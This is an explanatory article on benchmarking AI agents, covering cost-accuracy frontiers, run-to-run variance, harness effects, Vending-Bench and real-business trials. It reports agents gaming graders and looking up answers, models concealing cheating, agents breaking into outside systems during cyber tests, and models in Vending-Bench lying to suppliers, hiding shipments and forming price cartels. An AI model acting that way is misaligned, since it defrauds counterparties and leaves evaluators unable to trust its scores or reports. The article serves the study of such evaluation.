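An agent can often raise its accuracy by making more attempts, but this costs more. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) therefore argued that evaluators should control for cost, and plotted the accuracy of coding agents against the cost of running them. In the 60,000-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9 per cent at least once in five. A harness that made five attempts and could tell which one had worked would score 18.5 percentage points higher with the same model, at five times the cost.

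HAL does this for every benchmark and marks the frontier, meaning the best accuracy available at each price. Suppose one agent solves 30 per cent of tasks for $10, a second solves 60 per cent for $50, and a third solves 40 per cent for $30. The third isn't on the frontier, even though it is more accurate than the first and cheaper than the second, because sending a random half of the tasks to the first agent and the rest to the second would solve 45 per cent for the same $30.

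The table gives some pairs from Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the public website.

| Benchmark | Model and harness | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | o3, Tool Calling | 9.2% | $111 |
| SciCode | o4-mini (low effort), Zero Shot | 9.2% | $2 |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5, SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 |
| AssistantBench | o3, Browser-Use | 38.8% | $15 |
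| AssistantBench | GPT-5, Browser-Use | 35.2% | $42 |

A ranking by accuracy alone would rank the two SciCode agents equally, though one costs 64 times as much as the other. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven. This is mostly due to its low price, since a very cheap agent can be on the frontier even if it fails most tasks.

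Prices also change faster than models do. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent after its release, which would have moved every point for that model. Counting tokens instead of dollars avoids this problem, but it can change which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks by tokens but in only one by dollars. Token counts are useful for comparing how efficiently models work, while dollar costs are more useful to buyers, provided someone keeps the prices up to date.

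### Reading the logs

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search 1,634 run logs from three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour. When people checked samples of what such searches flagged, 87 to 100 per cent of the flags were correct. Nobody measured how much of the behaviour the searches missed.

About 40 per cent of failed tasks involved an obstacle the model didn't cause, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. Some of those failures would have happened to any model, so they lower every score and make good agents look more alike. Agents that checked their own work succeeded more often, though this may be partly because easy tasks are easier to check.

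The logs also contained errors that differ in severity but receive the same score. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or books a flight with the wrong credit card.

For τ-bench, HAL used a harness from the benchmark's official repository that first shows the model a few worked examples. Some of those examples turned out to be actual test tasks, so the team discarded the results after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The problem had not been visible in the accuracy figures.

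HAL's website now lists 26,597 runs, but Princeton University has stopped adding new models to focus on reliability. The top entries date from 2025, so the site can't rank the leading models of late 2026. A newer project, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, also reports quality and cost for agents meant to handle many kinds of work without customization.

### How many runs are enough?

Most of HAL's figures come from a single pass through each benchmark, because repeating the expensive ones would have cost too much. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes a fair comparison needs. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference δ between two agents, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each agent needs roughly

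n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

passes, where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from one pass to the next. The median σ in their experiment was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, while for a 10-point difference one pass may do.

Those numbers apply to a benchmark with 500 tasks, and chance matters more with fewer. HAL's small version of SWE-bench Verified has 50, so if its individual tasks are just as noisy, σ would be about 4.7 points and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 90 passes. HAL's top two scores on it are 72 and 68 per cent, a difference of two tasks.

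Later studies suggest that a few runs are enough to rank agents whose scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up existing programs, ran eight agents three times each. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last each time, and the others swapped places only with close neighbours.

An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. On one task in *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single coding task 52 times per set-up. Because of this kind of variation,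 it follows Bjarnason and colleagues in recommending that evaluators run each task several times, calculate how many runs they need, and report both the best and the worst of several attempts (pass@k and pass^k).

The HAL team's own answer is a separate measure of reliability, which it introduced in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and updates in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. One component scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as

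consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first version of the formula contained a statistical slip that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, and outside readers had to point it out.

An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so the score is of little use without accuracy. According to Princeton University, newer models are clearly more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

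### How much of a score is due to the harness?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their three models in two harnesses. These are the average percentages of tasks solved at temperature 0.

| Model | nano-agent (minimal) | R2E-Gym (more features) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4 | 19.2 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8 | 35.4 |

The richer harness raised Qwen3-32B's score by 6 points and lowered Devstral-2's by more than 28. It also reversed the order of the two weaker models. In a standard decomposition of these six scores, the model accounts for 74 per cent of the variation, the harness for 6 per cent, and how well a particular model suits a particular harness for the remaining 20 per cent. The shares would differ with other models, but because a harness affects some models differently from others, no single correction can remove its effect from a score. On HAL's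 web tasks, too, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's in another.

CORE-Bench Hard gives a more recent example. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. No agent in HAL's previous harness scores above 51.1 per cent, so switching harnesses raised the same model's score by at least 26 points. Manual grading then raised it to 95.5 per cent, because the automatic grader had rejected correct work, and Princeton University declared the benchmark solved. The choice of harness therefore affects scores on other benchmarks besides ARC-AGI-3, which has two official harnesses.

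An agent's success also depends on the environment in which it does a task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared two versions of the same eight office tasks, one set in a whole simulated company and the other in a small environment that an expert built for the task. The small environments raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 79.5 to 85.8 per cent, Grok 4.6's from 65.3 to 78.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59.7 to 66.7. Much of the difference is probably because the expert had already selected the relevant documents, so the agent had less searching to do. The ranking stayed the same, but absolute scores in most benchmarks are likely to be too high for the same reason.

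Some differences come from the service hosting the model rather than from the model or the harness. One company that hosts open models replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated version under the same name, so results from before and after the change are for different models. If a server refuses a request because of heavy traffic and the harness doesn't try again, the benchmark may count the failed request as a wrong answer.

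### Looked-up answers and satisfied graders

A capable agent can also get a high score in ways the designers didn't intend. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman separate two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, for instance by finding it online during the test, so this can happen even with a benchmark published after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. Both work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and searched its old test logs for both kinds of cheating.

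| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a solution due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds averaged over many models. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more capable models in the logs, succeeded using answers from the web. CAISI adds that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. The internal CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, so an agent that finds a loophole in one task can gain almost 7 percentage points.

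Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates are much higher than CAISI's, but they don't show that cheating has become more common, because AISI also counted failed attempts and used different tasks. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it, so auditors who read only the reasoning would miss much of the cheating.

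Audits also differ in what they count as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out an action whose commands reveal its purpose, and lists 11 borderline cases separately. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses a language model to help rate each of 1,300 runs from 0 to 1, where about 0.3 marks the first suspicious step and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the finished work. A lower threshold would count some innocent exploration as cheating, while a higher one would leave out failed attempts to cheat.

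The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the Laguna coding models, states that all four agent benchmarks used to test them let agents look up solutions to some degree. The developer closed one leak, in the version histories stored with the tasks, and found no significant cheating in its own runs. HAL's search found that an agent had located the official answer in eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. But the agents in Engländer and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored complete solutions made available to them, so models seem to differ a great deal in whether they take such shortcuts.

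*CheatBench* (2026) measures cheating directly by planting opportunities for it in ten kinds of task, and found it common among current agents. The paper notes that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities.

### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

An agent that recognizes a benchmark can search for its answers, and it may also behave more carefully than it would with real customers. Princeton University's audit of its own GAIA harness found that the names of folders holding attached files included the benchmark's name. The correct answers were also in a file the agent could access, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosts copies of them. The team has closed all three routes. It does not report how often agents noticed the name, which would be hard to count because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

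Blocking known websites helps only until someone posts another copy, and evaluators can't cut off internet access for GAIA because many of its questions require it. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators routinely search the logs, close the loopholes they find, and state in the prompt what is allowed.

In 2026, some agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real systems while their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access, and they broke into outside organizations' systems without authorization. These were mainly failures of environment design, because the network did not enforce the isolation that the prompts described. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting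 evidence that their surroundings were real. Its first search, of 141,000 logs, missed the fourth case, and a later search of 481 million found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A similar incident at AISI had a different cause. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of that test.

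## Vending-Bench: a simulated business with no known best score

In *Vending-Bench*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine and is scored on the money it ends up with. Nobody knows the highest score it could get, whereas most of the benchmarks above have a known best score, such as solving every task or spending every pull on the best arm. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed it to test whether a model could keep doing simple work sensibly over a very long run. Their company, Andon Labs, tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses.

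### Running the machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent can search the web, send emails and check its stock, while a second agent does the physical work of filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The harness shows the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but lets it keep unlimited notes.

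The first days of a run go roughly like this:

1. The agent looks up popular products and nearby wholesalers, and emails several of them.
2. The next morning it has replies. GPT-4o writes these, using what a web search turns up about the real company at that address. The agent places an order, with quantities, a delivery address and an account number.
3. A confirmation gives an arrival date a few days away. On that date the goods may not arrive until the afternoon, and a further email reports when they are in storage.
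4. The agent has the machine filled and sets prices. Each morning it learns what sold, and it has to reorder before it runs out.

GPT-4o also sets three hidden numbers for each product: a reference price, the normal daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales react to price. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds noise. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1, sells six a day at $2, and loses 1.5 per cent of its sales for every 1 per cent added to the price. Its daily profit is $6.00 at $2.00 and $5.63 at $2.50. The best price is about $2.17, which yields $6.13. Because of the noise, an agent would need many days to detect that 13-cent difference in daily profit, so in this example it gains more by keeping the slots full than by perfecting its prices.

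A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale value.

### The first results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also played for five hours through a chat interface. The table gives some of the results.

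| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude's average doesn't describe a typical run. Only three of its five runs ended above the starting $500, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days without a sale.

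Those failures still scored quite well. Claude's worst run made no sales but scored $476, more than GPT-4o averaged while selling 258 items. Runs were limited by messages, not days, so an agent that got stuck early paid the daily fee fewer times.

The limit also distorts the comparison with the person, who got through only 67 days and earned about $5 a day. Going by the published averages, o3-mini's runs lasted about 107 days and earned less than $4 a day, so o3-mini finished ahead of the person mainly because it ran for longer. Claude earned about $14 a day and, on average, was clearly ahead in both total and daily earnings.

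### How long runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning a delivery was due. The goods hadn't arrived yet, so the agent got an error and concluded that something had gone badly wrong, when it only needed to wait a few hours.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him shorter and shorter deadlines, ending with one second. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini described its actions in words instead of calling the tools. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but much later it reread an email, noticed the date and started selling again.

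A model's context window is the text it can read at once. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full window can't be the whole explanation for why models stop selling. They compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of 0.17 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window filled up.

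The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full context windows cause collapses, since an agent that sends more messages per day would reach any milestone, including a full window or a collapse, on an earlier day. A better test changed only the size of the window. GPT-4o mini also declined with 10,000 tokens, and it did worse with 60,000 than with 30,000, though with only five runs per setting, chance could have had a large effect on these results.

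### The successor and its scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* fixes the length of a run at one year, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Unsold stock doesn't count, and an agent can no longer save on fees by getting stuck. Conditions are also harsher. Some suppliers overcharge or change the deal, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

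The table combines the September leaderboard with two later reports: Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and 新智元's Chinese news item from November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
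| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models no longer lose coherence during a run. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and stand out by getting good prices from suppliers. For these models, the benchmark now largely tests how well they buy rather than whether they stay coherent.

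Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and remembered from the original paper that each product has a reference price, base sales and an elasticity. This contamination doesn't seem to have helped. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed orders too small for the bulk discounts, and paid about 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's poor result to caution.

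### A few very expensive runs

Each score is an average of five or six runs, and whether the gaps between scores are significant depends on what the ± means. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333. If the ± is the standard deviation across runs, that lead is about four times its standard error and hard to attribute to chance. If the ± is the standard error of the average, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 don't differ significantly under either reading.

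More runs would help, but a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in model fees. By the formula of Bjarnason and colleagues, reliably detecting a $1,000 difference between two models as variable as Astra would take about 18 runs of each, or nearly $15,000 for Astra alone. That assumes the optimistic reading of the ±; the other reading would require about 90 runs of each and $73,000 for Astra. The problem is much less severe for cheaper models such as GPT-6 Sol, which costs $104 a run.

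### What can stand in for the best score?

Regret can't be calculated for Vending-Bench because the best possible score is unknown. This doesn't affect the ranking, since measuring every score against the same number would leave the order unchanged. But nobody can tell whether $16,484 is close to the best possible score or far below it. One run may also score higher than another because it had better suppliers, and without regret, an evaluator can't remove that luck from the scores the way one can in a bandit problem.

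Andon Labs has therefore estimated that good play would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes this as what a strong human strategy could reach. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26 per cent of that estimate. This suggests that the models have room to improve, but the estimate comes from a calculation rather than an actual run, and an agent could in principle beat it. If the estimate for good play were $30,000, the same balance would be 55 per cent of the estimate.

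Another remedy is to let agents compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and each is judged against its rivals. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Grok had earned $1,300 more than Opus when each played alone. As with game ratings, an agent's result depends on who else is playing. Agents can also raise their scores together by agreeing not to undercut one another, and Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games.

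Human scores would be the easiest reference to interpret, but collecting them would take the most work. At one minute per message, a person would need 50 to 100 hours to complete one simulated year, and a fair comparison would need several people.

None of these remedies explains why an agent earned what it did. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about their causes, and it scores parts of the agent's work separately. Other recent business simulations trace gains and losses to particular actions.

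### Profit by deception

The agent's prompt in Vending-Bench 2 includes the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", so a lie that lowers a supplier's price raises the score.

Claude Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged these amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The competitor matched the $1.00 price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most refund requests.

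Models also recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule will miss some lies about figures that were no longer in the context, so the true number of lies is probably higher.

Models can do well on Vending-Bench without deception. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than any of these three models. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It ended up with less money than its predecessor, which had formed a cartel, though two averages can't show that refusing to collude was the reason. Profit alone doesn't distinguish honest earnings from fraudulent ones, so conduct has to be reported with it. It is also unclear how well these lies predict behaviour towards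 real suppliers, because a model that recognizes the simulation, as Fable 5.2 did, may believe that nobody is being cheated.

### EconEvals: a known optimum and tests with no right answer

*EconEvals* (2025) trades some realism for tasks whose best answer a program can compute. Its agents buy supplies on a budget, assign workers to tasks, or set prices. They don't know everything that determines the result, so they have to learn by trial and error.

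Unlike Vending-Bench, this invented purchasing problem has a known best score. An office has $180 to seat as many people as possible, and each person needs a chair and a place at a desk. Chairs cost $10. A small desk costs $30 and seats one person, and a large desk costs $50 and seats two, but the buyer can learn how many people a desk seats only by trying it. An agent that sticks to small desks seats four people. A program can check every affordable purchase and find that two large desks, one small desk and five chairs would seat five. The agent has reached 80 per cent of the optimum, and its regret is one person.

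Because a program generates the tasks, the designers can also make them harder than the paper's own top level, using larger problems to distinguish between models that reach 100 per cent. *EconEvals* describes its environments as more stylized than end-to-end simulations. No supplier in them goes bankrupt or lies, and an agent that excels at these problems might still mishandle a late delivery.

The paper's litmus tests present choices with no correct answer. One measures how an agent balances efficiency against equality when it acts as a manager dividing piecework between a fast worker and a slow one. Giving all the work to the fast worker gets the most done but leaves the slow one with no pay. Another measures whether agents that set prices tend to compete or collude, which Vending-Bench Arena reveals only incidentally.

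A litmus test can still give a misleading result if the agent is incompetent. For example, a model that divides work almost at random will appear to favor equality. An evaluator can check for this by telling the model to maximize output and seeing whether it succeeds.

### Real shops and real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. An agent in the first Vending-Bench can also sell at a loss, but customers can't negotiate discounts or make offers, because a formula calculates sales from the price.

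According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company later installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms, where customers sent requests over a workplace chat. It used what it learned from these trials to make Vending-Bench 2 messier.

Some failures occur in both the simulation and real businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to a Gemini agent with a budget of $21,000. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on set-up costs. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the context window, saying that the agent forgot orders once they dropped out of it. The agents in the original simulation also lost track of orders.

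The simulation leaves out the problem of finding customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports on an agent that had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. The agent spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people, gained five users and earned nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. The experimenters voided the invoices, but a simulation wouldn't have put strangers at risk in this way.

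In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial that Andon Labs published in December 2026, three models each founded five businesses, such as a same-day printer of funeral programmes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and a way to take payments, and that no human could help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money.

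| Model | Sales | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

Astra, the official winner, sold nothing, and an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten it. τ-bench had the same weakness, since an agent that did nothing outscored GPT-4o on its airline tasks. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. The ranking is also uncertain, because Astra's lead over Claude is $113, with a standard error of about $88, and a single business accounts for half of Claude's total losses.

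The short horizon explains much of the result. A business can learn what sells by spending money on advertising in the first days, but 77 hours leave little time to profit from that information. Few people would turn a profit that soon after founding a company. Over a year, Claude's 11 customers might have been worth more than Astra's savings, but the trial can't show this.

These trials mostly test something Vending-Bench doesn't, so they don't show that its simulated profits are wrong. Vending-Bench starts with a machine on a busy street and customers who come every day. Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench but made 11 of the 12 real sales.
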